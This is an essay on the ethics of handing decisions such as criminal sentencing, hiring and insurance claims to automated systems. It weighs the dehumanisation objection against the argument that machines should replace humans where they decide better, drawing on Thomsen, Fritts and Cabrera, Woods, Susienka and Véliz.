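# When automated systems should replace human decision-makers: the dehumanisation objection and the outperformance requirement

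## Handing a decision from a person to a system

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as which job applicants get an interview, how much a benefit claimant receives, how long an offender spends in prison, or what a clause in a contract means. Organisations use it mainly because it is fast and consistent and lets a small staff handle a large caseload. The same features also create risks. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, warns that a single fault, such as out-of-date data, can quickly affect many people, and that software may repeat or amplify discrimination in its training data.

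Apart from these practical matters, there are two arguments about whether to automate a decision at all. Some critics raise the dehumanisation objection, that an automated decision wrongs the person it concerns even when it is correct, either because no human made it or because it treats that person as less than a person. Under the outperformance requirement, a system may replace a human only if it decides better and more safely than that human does. Judging either argument requires a fairly exact idea of what an institution hands over when it automates a decision and what it keeps.

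### Deciding and advising

In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, a chapter on criminal sentencing, the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen (2020) defines automated decision-making as software whose output "is or becomes a decision". In court, he adds, the output must ordinarily determine the sentence. "Ordinarily" allows for exceptions, so an occasional successful appeal does not make the system merely an adviser.

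In decision support, a system gives its output to a person, who still makes the decision. For example, a judge uses decision support when she reads a risk score before choosing a sentence. If the court instead carries out whatever sentence a program returns, it has automated the decision.

The same program can make a prediction or a decision, depending on how the institution uses its output. The ICO's guidance gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients into urgency categories. The sorting alone is a prediction about each patient. It becomes an automated decision when the hospital treats patients in that order without anyone seriously reviewing it.

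British data protection law counts a decision as "solely automated" if it has no meaningful human involvement, so a decision can be solely automated even when a person approves it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what counts as meaningful. Someone trained to understand the system must look at the relevant facts before the decision takes effect, and must have the authority to change it. They must do this for every person concerned, not just in occasional spot checks. Designing the system or merely typing in the data does not count as involvement. A factory has therefore automated the decision if its software predicts each worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift. But if a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the record and then decides to issue a warning, the manager has made the decision.

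The legal boundary varies between countries. The ICO excludes cases where software only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as refusing a type of payment card that a shop does not take. A new Australian obligation, quoted in techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*, is broader, covering programs that do something "substantially and directly related to making" a decision, which could include a good deal of decision support. For the moral questions, Thomsen's test is probably the better guide, because it directly concerns what determines the outcome in the ordinary case.

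### What stays human in an automated sentence

Suppose a man breaks into a shop and steals the money in the till. A court convicts him, an official enters the offence and some details about him into a program, and the program returns "four months' imprisonment", which the court imposes. Under Thomsen's definition, the sentence is fully automated, even though people made several of the choices that produced it.

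The prosecutor first chooses the charge. The same wrongdoing often fits several offences with very different penalties, so this choice can greatly change the sentence before the program runs. The designers can write mitigating circumstances into the program, so that the sentence falls by a set amount when they are present, but somebody has to establish whether a particular burglar's circumstances were mitigating. Thomsen gives that task to the judge, and says he cannot conceive of a plausible sentencing system without substantial judicial involvement.

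He was writing in 2020, and part of this is out of date. A current language model can read a case file and propose a finding on mitigation, so leaving such findings to a judge is now more of a choice than a technical necessity. The underlying difficulty remains. *Criminal Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*, an article on what philosophers of punishment call the input problem, starts from the facts that a sentencing algorithm needs information about the particular case and that describing a crime adequately is often highly complex. Whoever supplies that description influences the result, so two judges who read the same evidence differently will get different sentences from the same program, however consistent it is.

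A judge who weighs the evidence and concludes that a burglar acted out of desperation has done more than enter data, even if a program then sets the length of the sentence. Anyone who raises the dehumanisation objection, that no human being considered the offender, therefore needs to say how much of this work, and which parts of it, a person would have to do to meet it.

### Rules, predictions and text

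"Automated" covers very different kinds of software, and an argument that succeeds against one kind may have no force against another.

In a rule-based program, people write the instructions and the computer follows them. The mathematics magazine *Plus* describes one long-serving criminal justice algorithm as an old-fashioned list of instructions for calculating a score, which a human could also follow. Such programs can be large and important. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool that sorts older Australians into funding levels for care as a "rules-based algorithm". Thomsen wants a rule-based program for sentencing too, with instructions drawn from a theory of just punishment, because he doubts that past sentences were sufficiently just for a program to learn from.

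A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to estimate how likely something is. Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect many examples with known outcomes, and a learning algorithm finds which features go with which outcome. Thomsen gives the example of rain, where weather records supply the known outcomes. In criminal justice the best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score an offender's risk of committing another crime. As Daly explains in *Artificial Administration in Action*, a COMPAS score compares information about the offender with data on a similar group, and does not give the specific likelihood that this individual will reoffend. "High risk" means, in effect, that people with similar records have often gone on to offend.

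A prediction of that kind becomes a decision when someone attaches a consequence to it, for instance a rule that anyone above a certain score stays in custody. The ICO describes an insurer whose software reads drivers' social media posts, classifies each driver as safe or unsafe, turns that classification into a risk score and uses the score to set the premium. People at the insurer chose to make premiums depend on the software's classification.

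Large language models, or language models for short, learn from large amounts of text and answer questions by predicting what text should come next. Unlike the other two kinds of system, people can use them for a task without first writing rules or gathering past examples. The same model can summarise a witness statement, suggest a sentence for an offender and give an opinion on what "vehicle" means in a statute. Most such uses don't involve deciding anything about a person; the ICO gives the example of summarising a meeting. A court could also combine the kinds by having a language model read the case file and fill in the fields that a rule-based program uses to calculate the sentence.

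### Two ways for a prediction to be wrong

A false positive is a wrong prediction that something will happen. For example, a program might predict that a burglar will offend again when he would not have, and he may spend extra months in prison as a result. A false negative is a wrong prediction that something will not happen, as when the program predicts that the burglar will not offend again but he breaks into another shop and harms its owner.

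Changing the cut-off score at which a program flags someone as dangerous can reduce false positives at the expense of more false negatives. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of 100 offenders will reoffend if released. A program flags 40 people and is right about 20 of them, so it produces 20 false positives and misses 10 reoffenders, who are the false negatives. If someone raises the cut-off so that the program flags only 20 people and is right about 14, false positives fall to 6 and false negatives rise to 16. The model is the same, but the person who chose the new cut-off has shifted some of the harm from offenders to future victims.

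False positives are also harder to discover. If the court keeps a man in prison because of a prediction, nobody finds out what he would have done outside.

The two terms apply to predictions, but a criminal sentence is not a prediction. A sentence is wrong when it is too severe or too lenient, and judging which it is requires some view of what the just sentence would have been.

### Thomsen's conditional argument

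That view is where Thomsen's case for automation begins. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. A properly designed sentencing system will come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. We have a moral reason to use whichever method of sentencing comes closest to the just sentence.
3. So we have a moral reason to use such a system (from 1 and 2).
4. We ought to use the method that the balance of reasons supports.
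5. If there is a reason for a method, and all else is equal, the balance of reasons supports it.
6. So, all else equal, we ought to use a properly designed sentencing system (from 3, 4 and 5).

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which Thomsen defends by comparing how people and programs combine many factors. He argues that people are bad at this, relying on mental shortcuts and afterwards giving reasons that sound better than the ones they acted on. A program can give each factor its own weight, account for factors that matter more in combination than alone, and apply the same calculation every time. It also removes the individual judge's biases and the luck of which judge an offender gets.

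He thinks anyone who believes there is such a thing as a just sentence should accept the second premise. Where people disagree about what a just sentence is, he proposes a way to combine their theories. The fourth and fifth premises are general principles about reasons and aren't specific to computers.

The form of the argument also works outside punishment. Its steps still follow if we substitute "the correct benefit award" or "the right reading of the contract" for "the just sentence", so it is a useful template for arguments about replacing human decision-makers in general.

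But if "properly designed" means "designed well enough to beat the judges", the first premise is true by definition, and a justice ministry can't use it to judge a particular product. Thomsen is making a more substantial claim about what competent people could build if they set out to apply a good theory of punishment. Even if that claim is true, a ministry still has to ask whether anyone has built such a system.

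### Where the argument can fail

Thomsen calls the argument conditional because its conclusion holds only "all else equal". An opponent can accept every premise and still reject automated sentencing if some other reason against it is strong enough.

He considers the three objections he regards as most prominent: loss of privacy, lack of transparency, and bias against minorities. He replies that a human judge does no better on any of them. A hand-written program needs no more information about the offender than a judge does. The state can publish the program in full, while no one can fully disclose how a judge thinks. And if the theory of punishment behind the program is harsher on some groups than on others, it would also be harsher on them when a human judge applied it.

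That reply looks much weaker against the dehumanisation objection. If the complaint is that no human being decided, pointing out that human judges have the same defect does not answer it. Thomsen would need to admit the difference between judge and program but deny that it makes automation wrong. He mentions this kind of reply and calls it perhaps the most interesting and underexplored, but does not develop it because he does not need it for his three objections. Even if an automated sentence wrongs the burglar in some way, it might still be the better choice if the alternative is a judge who would give him a year too many.

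The argument also fails if the first premise is false, and Thomsen himself raises the strongest reason to doubt it. In some countries, he says, politicians have won support for decades by appealing to poorly informed public demands for harsher punishment (penal populism), while judges have used their discretion to soften the result. Automation would remove that discretion, and the people writing the program would be under the same political pressure, so they would probably make it at least as harsh as the existing rules. The system a legislature commissioned could then give sentences that are less just than those of the judges it replaced. Thomsen concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in principle but that we may be obliged not to try it.

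We may also be unable to tell whether the premise is true. *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the philosophy of punishment, imagines a sentencing algorithm that seems very good at its job and concludes that we largely lack the ethical resources to compare it with a judge. Van Wingerden and Plesnicar, in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, make a similar point about gradual reform, arguing that we cannot know whether a change is an improvement without knowing what ideal it is meant to approach. Their own standard is legitimacy, which is not obviously the same as closeness to a just sentence, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

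If a system is no better than the judge it would replace, engineers can improve it or a legislature can commission a better one. But if automation itself wrongs people, making the system more accurate does not remove the wrong, though the added accuracy may help outweigh it.

Some institutions already let systems make decisions rather than only advise on them. The Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* describes an Australian program, introduced in 2025, that places older people who need care at home in one of eight funding levels. The government has removed the power to override the result by hand. In Britain, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) found that many employers who automate their hiring are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment*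 (2026) reports that many of them do not realise it.

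## What people mean when they call automated decisions dehumanising

People who dislike automated decisions often call them dehumanising, cold or impersonal. These words cover several complaints, some of which would apply equally to a human official working from a rulebook. To judge the dehumanisation objection, we need to separate these complaints, and a good place to start is what people tell researchers who show them automated decisions and ask for their views.

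### What people say

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues invited 19 people to a laboratory in a small British city and showed each of them 15 invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone. It had refused a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest insurance because of data from a sensor in the car, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight, or frozen a bank account on suspicion of money laundering. Most cases came with a short explanation of the decision. The participants thought aloud while they rated how fair the process was and whether the person deserved the outcome.

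Many people reacted first to the absence of a human. One called it impersonal for a machine to refuse someone a promotion based on some data points, and said sarcastically that this really makes an employee feel valued. Others missed having a chance to negotiate.

The remark about reducing a human being to a percentage, which gave the paper its title, is a different complaint. The participant who made it objected to judging a man by how often people like him succeed, without looking at his own ability. The same objection would apply to a bank clerk who turned him down after consulting a table of default rates. Participants also complained about missing facts (a borrower who stopped repaying might have fallen terminally ill) and about outcomes that the person could have done nothing to change. But they weren't all hostile. One thought it fair to refuse a loan if the explanation told the applicant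 how much more income he needed, and another doubted that fairness applied at all to a computer that just follows instructions.

No case in the study had a human decision-maker, so it can't show how many of these complaints a human would have avoided. The researchers did not measure dignity in their two follow-up online studies, of 325 and 65 people. They left out psychologists' standard questions about whether a decision-maker treats people with dignity and respect, partly because early testers found them hard to apply to a computer. When participants in these studies compared several explanations of one decision, they most disliked the kind that likened the person affected to a single past customer.

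For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The groups discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. Participants were happy to let a machine issue a parking fine. They did not trust it with questions of justice, or with whether an applicant would get on with a team, because they thought it applied rigid criteria and missed what some of them called soft factors. Participants valued human decision-makers' ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system, which the researchers named "negotiability".

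One German participant said that if every employer used the same system, a rejected applicant could send a thousand applications and get the same answer each time, whereas institutions now apply different criteria. This complaint is mainly about power, and it would also apply to a single human official who controlled all hiring.

The workshops took place in late 2019, and some of what participants said about the technology is out of date. They had yes-or-no matching in mind, whereas a current language model can read a covering letter and comment on its tone. But the lack of negotiability has more to do with the employer than with the technology, because a more capable system does not give applicants a way to respond if they have none.

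### Measuring the feeling

Recruiters share the worry. *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem* (Fritts and Cabrera, 2021) discusses the HR Research Institute's 2019 survey of 484 human-resources professionals. Respondents cited the "dehumanization of the recruitment process" more often than any other ethical concern about hiring algorithms, including bias. The survey report barely explains what they meant by it. Only about 10% said their company used AI heavily in hiring, so most were judging tools they had seen little of. They also had a stake, since the human part of recruitment is their job.

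More recent work measures whether the people affected feel dehumanised. Psychologists use the term "organisational dehumanisation" for a person's belief that an organisation treats them as an object or an interchangeable part. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* distinguishes this belief from ordinary dissatisfaction, because someone can dislike a job without thinking that the employer sees them as a tool.

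Caesens, Brison and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of algorithmic resume screening on applicants' perceptions*, ran three experiments with 249, 210 and 392 people, the last group all job seekers. Participants imagined applying for a job at an invented company. Some read that AI software would screen their CVs, and the rest read that the human-resources team would. On a seven-point scale of organisational dehumanisation, those who read about the software rated the company roughly 0.7 points higher in the first experiment, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the third. They also found the company less attractive and were more willing to speak badly of it.

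In the second and third experiments, some participants learned that they had passed the screening and others that they had failed. The software had much the same effect on both groups, so disappointment at failing does not fully explain why people felt dehumanised. Feeling dehumanised is also distinct from feeling unfairly treated, since each explained part of the company's loss of appeal.

The wording of the experiments weakens the result somewhat. The advert said that the human team would carry out "an in-depth screening", while the software would "automatically select" candidates. Some participants may have been reacting to the difference between a careful reading and a quick one.

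Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*, studied people who already have a job. In three online experiments, nearly 700 participants imagined that either an AI system or a human manager was deciding on their promotion or reviewing their performance. CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* reports that those who imagined the AI system felt less committed to the employer and more inclined to leave, and that the effect was stronger in companies with a family-like culture. Choi suggests keeping AI for less critical tasks such as the first screening of applications, but Caesens and colleagues found that people felt dehumanised at that stage.

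### Eight meanings and one rejected application

All these experiments measure what people feel or believe. Whether an automated decision dehumanises anyone depends on what "dehumanise" means, and the philosopher David Livingstone Smith has found at least eight meanings in the scholarly literature. Fritts and Cabrera reproduce his list.

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The company's software compares her CV with those of past employees, gives her a score below the cut-off and sends her a polite rejection within minutes. Nobody at the company reads her application. The table applies each of Smith's eight meanings, slightly shortened, to her case.

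| Meaning of "dehumanising" | Could it be true of this rejection? |
|---|---|
| Subjecting people to indignities, or treating them merely as means | Possibly, if the company shows no regard for her own interests |
| Likening people in words to animals or objects | No. The email is polite |
| Denying people's subjectivity, individuality, agency or distinctively human attributes | Possibly. Her score depends on how other people with similar CVs turned out |
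| Denying that people have mental states | No. The managers know that she will be disappointed |
| Treating people in a way that erodes or obstructs their human attributes | Hardly, from one rejection. Perhaps, from years of them |
| Thinking of people as inanimate objects | No. Nobody at the company thought about her |
| Thinking of people as less human than one's own group | Not because of the software |
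| Thinking of people as subhuman creatures | Not because of the software |

Several of these meanings require somebody to hold a degrading belief about the applicant, but in this case nobody formed any belief about her. The managers who bought the software probably think of applicants as ordinary people whose CVs they have no time to read. A manager who despised some group could choose criteria that excluded its members, which would be dehumanising in the worst sense, but he could do the same without software by giving his staff written instructions.

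Three meanings are harder to dismiss. One, from Immanuel Kant, is that someone was treated merely as a means, or used for another's purposes with no regard for their own. Every employer uses applicants to fill posts, so this objection applies only if the employer also disregards the applicants' purposes. A related charge is indignity. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* distinguishes an intrinsic dignity, which all human beings have and nobody can take away, from a dignity of status, which humiliation can damage. A polite private email does little to humiliate anyone. The more serious claim is that the company acted as if the applicant lacked intrinsic dignity, and whether it did depends on what respecting someone as a person requires.

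Her complaint about percentages is that the company denied her individuality. This is accurate in that the software scored her by comparing her with other people. A recruiter who has learned from experience that people with gaps in their CVs tend to leave early also judges her by other people, though probably less consistently. Whether the software or the recruiter wrongs her is a question about statistical evidence, and it arises whether or not a computer is involved.

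Some experimental evidence supports the charge that automated assessment erodes human attributes. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes research in which people who thought a machine was assessing them ranked their logical qualities highest and their intuitive ones lowest, a sharp departure from how they had described themselves in an ordinary survey days earlier. Gabbiadini et al. (2025), who used a real AI recruiting system in one of their three studies, found that assessment by AI lowered people's belief in their own abilities. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments, with almost 1,200 people in all, in which those monitored by an algorithm generally felt less autonomous than those monitored by a human.

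These effects are short-term, and people who hide their emotions from an assessor still have them. The effects also depend on how an organisation presents the system. In Schlund and Zitek's work, people minded algorithmic monitoring less when its stated purpose was to help them develop rather than to evaluate them.

### Leaving out the human

Fritts and Cabrera doubt that the recruiters in the 2019 survey meant "dehumanising" in any of the usual scholarly senses. Smith thinks the essential sense is regarding people as subhuman, and the standard example is how the Nazis regarded Jews. Nobody thinks CV-screening software does anything like that, and Fritts and Cabrera add that the comparison would be offensive.

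They think the recruiters meant something else, which they call "leaving out the human". In this sense, an organisation dehumanises a process when it removes people from a task that people had always done. Writers on autonomous weapons already use the word this way when they say that war becomes dehumanised as soldiers withdraw from the battlefield.

Of the two senses, only regarding people as subhuman is wrong by definition. Fritts and Cabrera compare the term in this sense to what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, one such as "cruel" that both describes and condemns. Leaving out the human can be harmless, as when someone buys a robot vacuum cleaner to sweep the floor.

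This distinction matters because it is easy to switch from one sense to the other in the middle of an argument. A hiring algorithm obviously leaves out the human, at least to some degree. If a critic calls this "dehumanising", listeners may hear a condemnation that nobody has yet argued for. The critic still has to explain why a person should be involved in hiring when nobody needs to be involved in vacuuming.

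Fritts and Cabrera also concede that their sense of "dehumanised" has no precise boundary, and that how far people must withdraw before a process counts as dehumanised will depend on the context. In the warehouse case, people wrote the job advert, chose which past employees to count as successes and set the cut-off, but no person considered the applicant.

### The argument from artificial values

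Fritts and Cabrera start with relationships to explain what might be wrong with leaving humans out of decisions. They borrow the philosopher James Rachels's idea that each kind of relationship has its own patterns of behaviour and its own norms about what people share with each other. A man treats his employees differently from his children, for example. By this test, employers have a real relationship with their employees and a real but thinner one with applicants. Fritts and Cabrera also assume that companies owe something to everyone their actions affect, not only to shareholders.

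Fritts and Cabrera then turn to values, using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of Twitter. People talk to each other for many reasons that are hard to weigh against one another. Twitter counts likes and retweets, and a user who starts to chase them has swapped those reasons for a simple score that the site's designers chose. Nguyen calls such values artificial. Fritts and Cabrera apply the term to values that come from someone else and have a clarity that ordinary human values lack.

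With these pieces, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In human relationships, including those at work, people value each other in complex ways that they can't fully spell out.
2. A hiring algorithm ranks people by values that its programmer gave it, with precise weights.
3. So an employer who replaces recruiters with an algorithm replaces human values with artificial ones.
4. This takes away something characteristic of human relationships, and so harms the one between employer and applicant.
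5. So there is a moral reason against doing it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Fritts and Cabrera give the example of a dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. While waiting her turn, she learns that the judges are going home and that an algorithm will assess film of her dancing, along with millions of other data points. They think she would be dismayed for two reasons. She knows how to reach a human audience but not a program. Even if she got the job, the victory would feel hollow, because her dancing would not have moved anyone. The finding by Caesens and colleagues that successful applicants also feel dehumanised fits the second reason.

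### Hiring by checklist

A person can apply artificial values too, which is a problem for this argument. Suppose the warehouse company scraps its software and employs a clerk to mark each CV against a scoring sheet. A relevant qualification adds ten points, each year of experience adds two, an unexplained gap subtracts five, and the company rejects anyone with fewer than fifteen points. The clerk did not choose these values, and the sheet fixes their weights exactly, so they are artificial on both counts, even though a human being reads the application. If artificial values harm the relationship between applicant and employer, the scoring sheet harms it as much as a program that does the same sums.

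Fritts and Cabrera could accept this and say that scoring sheets are dehumanising too. That position is defensible, because they place their argument in a twentieth-century tradition of criticising industrial society, and people complained about faceless bureaucracies long before anyone sold hiring software. But the objection would then be to rigid scoring, and putting a person back into the process would not answer it.

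They could also say that the clerk might notice something the sheet leaves out and speak up for the applicant. They do stress that the person behind the CV never affects an algorithm's values. This seems to me the best version of their argument, but it depends on how much freedom the clerk has. A clerk with strict orders to follow the sheet can't help anyone, while a company could set its software to pass unusual applications to a manager. Negotiability, as Woodruff and colleagues call it, protects the applicant, and an employer can provide or refuse it whether it uses a clerk or software.

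Newer software poses a different problem for the argument. A language model that assesses applications has no list of weights that a programmer chose, and its makers cannot say exactly how it trades experience against enthusiasm. It therefore lacks the clarity that was half of what made values artificial, but people do not seem to find this reassuring. Some workshop participants found deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models, eerie because it seemed to make up its own rules. If people dislike software both with and without clear weights, clarity is probably not what bothers them.

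The example of the dancer's hollow victory holds up better against these objections, because she wanted her dancing to move a person, and a program can't be moved. But a clerk with a scoring sheet wouldn't be moved either. The loss also matters less for most jobs than for ballet, though Fritts and Cabrera regard this as a difference of degree. It matters less, too, if software only screens the applications and people choose among the remaining candidates, which is one of the compromises they suggest.

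Fritts and Cabrera acknowledge that the judges' capacity to be moved, which made the human audition valuable, also lets prejudice in. Suppose the dancer gives the same performance to judges who have each had a bad experience with someone who looks vaguely like her. Without realising it, they are less open to being moved, and she does not get the job. Fritts and Cabrera think employers may have to settle this trade-off case by case.

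### Whether the feeling is evidence of a wrong

A critic might say that so many people feel dehumanised by automated decisions that something must be wrong with those decisions, even if no one has yet found the right argument. By contrast, the legal scholar Woods argues in *Robophobia* (2022) that people are biased against machines that make decisions, and that this bias does harm by leading them to choose worse human decision-makers over better automated ones.

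Much of his evidence comes from psychological research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a person's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better. In some of the studies he cites, patients preferred a human medical provider even after researchers told them the human was less effective. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who trusted an algorithm lost almost all their confidence in it once they saw it make a mistake, while human mistakes did not have this effect.

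Researchers have offered several explanations. Some people seem to accept that the algorithm is better on average, but gamble on a human because they think only a human might get their case exactly right. Others fear that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them, a concern psychologists call uniqueness neglect.

Woods points to an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon had already abandoned when Reuters reported in 2018 that it favoured men. He says that none of the coverage he cites showed the tool to be worse than the human process it was meant to replace. An employer that keeps biased human screeners because it fears bad publicity harms the applicants whom those screeners wrongly turn away. Woods considers a preference for humans harmless when the person who holds it bears most of the risk, as when a patient picks a less skilled human surgeon, but harmful when it falls on others,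 as when the public insists on human judges or recruiters. He therefore rejects any right to have a human do certain tasks, and would use machines wherever they do better than people, and sometimes earlier if they are likely to improve soon.

Woods accepts that algorithms may hurt some groups while helping people on average, and that they may give too much power to the companies that own them. He also cites evidence that people sometimes trust machines too much. The term "robophobia" therefore describes only part of the problem, since the public apparently trusts machines too little in some cases and too much in others.

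I think Woods's argument works against one kind of complaint but not another. If an applicant objects to software because she expects it to misjudge her, and it judges people like her more accurately than recruiters do, she is mistaken and the research helps to explain why. But people can feel dehumanised without expecting an error. In the experiments by Caesens and colleagues, applicants who passed the software's screening had no reason to object to the result, yet they still rated the company as more dehumanising. Woods says that a preference for the human touch is often a preference for something that a robot lacks by definition. That may be so, but it doesn't make the preference irrational. Most people would rather have an apology from the person who hurt them than from that person's email software, and this preference doesn't depend on a mistake about the software's accuracy.

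*The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) describes two ways in which automated decisions dehumanise people, and such a feeling might be a response to them. The first is that a person receives a judgement of their worth from a machine. The second is that people treat conscience as irrelevant to a decision in which a human decider would have felt its pressure. On this view, people who know that others can judge them for a decision usually think about it longer, and they may feel troubled afterwards by a mistake they made through prejudice. A program has no such feelings, and the people who run it may not have them either if they pass the moral burden to the program.

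This is a better explanation than artificial values, because it identifies what the missing person would have contributed. The checklist is still a problem for it, though. A recruiter who rejects 300 applicants in an afternoon probably feels very little about any one of them, and a clerk with a scoring sheet can blame the sheet. A manager who worries about where to set the software's cut-off may be more conscientious than either. So the account supports requiring that someone take the decision seriously, but only sometimes that a human make it. Bridewell and colleagues expect AI to take over more such roles and say that society needs to reconcile itself to this.

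Caesens and colleagues compared software with an attentive human team. A further experiment could help show what people are reacting to by adding a clerk who applies a fixed scoring sheet and a program that applies the same sheet. If applicants felt equally dehumanised by both, their complaint would be about rigid treatment, which employers could fix without giving up automation. If only the program made them feel dehumanised, either the absence of a person would matter in itself or people would be prejudiced against machines, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

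Differences in how strongly people have this feeling also don't show whether it is justified. Woods notes that people in finance, who have long relied on models, are less averse to algorithms, so the feeling may fade as automated screening becomes ordinary. That would fit his diagnosis, but it could also mean that people had got used to being wronged. Similarly, the stronger reaction that Shin and colleagues found in family-like companies might be mere sentiment, or a fair response to an employer that promised personal treatment and then broke the promise.

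The feeling is unpleasant whatever its source, which gives employers some reason to avoid causing it. They may not be able to talk people out of it. Woods hopes education will teach the public to trust machines where they outperform people. But the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment with nearly 250 people which suggests that applicants do not believe an employer who says its AI is unbiased, and may resent the claim.

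## Whether a correct automated decision can still fail to respect the person

Some philosophers argue that certain automated decisions wrong people even when the decisions are correct, and whether or not those people feel dehumanised. Feeling dehumanised doesn't prove that anyone has done wrong.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), makes this argument about judges, doctors and others whose decisions matter greatly to the people in their care. She doubts that AI can ever be neutral, but she imagines a system that always reaches the same conclusion as human experts and asks what the person being judged or treated would still lose.

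### Recognition respect

Her answer relies on a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect is the esteem people earn, for example by being honest or playing the violin well. Recognition respect, which nobody has to earn, means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. A judge who thinks very little of a murderer's character still owes him recognition respect, so she must not, for instance, lengthen his sentence to please the public gallery.

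In numbered steps, Susienka's argument is roughly this:

1. Judges, doctors and some other decision-makers owe recognition respect to the particular people they decide about, because of the roles they hold.
2. When a decision will profoundly affect someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight, which means endorsing the judgement for this person while understanding what it will do to his life.
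3. A system cannot bear moral weight, and an official who merely reports the system's output does not bear it either.
4. So when a system decides, nobody bears the weight, and the person does not receive the respect that the decision-maker owes him.
5. None of this depends on a mistake, so the system can wrong him by giving the right answer.

Strictly speaking, people commit the wrong in step 5 by handing the decision to the system. This differs from what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where an autonomous system causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame, because in Susienka's cases there may be no harm.

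She limits the argument to high-stakes decisions made by people who already have a relationship with the person affected, so it does not cover parking fines. She also says it applies mainly to predictive and generative AI rather than to older rule-based software. The second limit is hard to defend, because the hand-written sentencing program that Thomsen proposes could not bear moral weight either.

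Most of the disagreement is likely to be about step 2. Darwall's definition concerns what people take into account when deciding how to act. The designers of a sentencing program could take defendants' status as persons into account by excluding degrading punishments and allowing for mitigation, without ever meeting a defendant. Susienka thinks respect also requires somebody to see the defendant as an individual and a moral equal, and to take responsibility for what happens to him.

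### A life sentence and a refused treatment

Suppose a court convicts a woman of murder and the judge reads out a life sentence generated by a program. Ten experienced judges would all have given her the same sentence. On Susienka's view, something is still missing, because nobody has considered what life in prison would mean for her and concluded that she should serve it. The judge may be courteous, but reading out the sentence no more makes it his own decision than it would make it a clerk's.

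The law sometimes puts human judges in a similar position. In England and Wales, murder carries a mandatory life sentence, and the judge chooses only the minimum time the offender must serve. A judge who thinks the mandatory sentence unjust cannot sincerely endorse it for the woman he is sentencing. If respect requires endorsement, he fails to respect her even though he has done everything the law allows. More plausibly, he can respect her by listening to her case and facing what he is imposing on her. But a judge could do the same when a program has fixed the sentence. Susienka could answer that members of Parliament, unlike a program, took responsibility for the mandatory sentence. But they took responsibility for sentencing murderers in general, and Susienka wants somebody to take responsibility for sentencing this woman.

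Her other case is a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. A man with cancer might get a letter from his insurer, whose software has correctly found that his policy excludes the only promising drug. The stakes are as high as in the murder case, but the relationship between decision-maker and patient is weaker. His doctor has a duty of care towards him but doesn't make this decision, and the claims reviewer who would otherwise make it has never met him. Step 1 is therefore less secure here, unless selling someone health insurance creates a similar duty, as it might. A human reviewer could read his records, understand that he will probably die sooner without the drug, and phone him to explain the decision, but he still wouldn't get the drug. Some patients would value the call, while others would find it hard to accept sympathy from the company that had just refused them.

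Suppose the software approves the drug. This changes the man's life as much as a refusal would, and again nobody has accepted responsibility for the decision, so the same argument implies that the insurer has wronged him, which is hard to believe. The argument is more convincing if it covers only decisions that impose a serious burden, since people who impose a burden on someone arguably owe it to that person to accept responsibility for it. This requirement would also be easier to satisfy, because an insurer could let its software approve claims and have people decide every refusal.

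### Whether a system could bear the weight

Susienka accepts that AI systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she argues that they cannot take moral responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness and emotions and do not share human vulnerability. Even if they could, she adds, we would still have to ask whether people may pass their duties to an agent that does not have the same relationships.

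Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues more fully that algorithms are not moral agents. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. She argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. At most it has a list of items called "values", perhaps with a number beside each. She concludes that it cannot act for moral reasons, because doing so requires having values.

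Some of what Véliz says about algorithms is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that an algorithm built to find customers for worthless degrees cannot decide to stop. Current language models often change an answer when a user gives them a good argument, and they refuse some tasks as unethical. Véliz could reply that a zombie would do all this too, but then her argument depends entirely on the claim that these systems feel nothing. She admits that she can't prove this, though she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they do feel.

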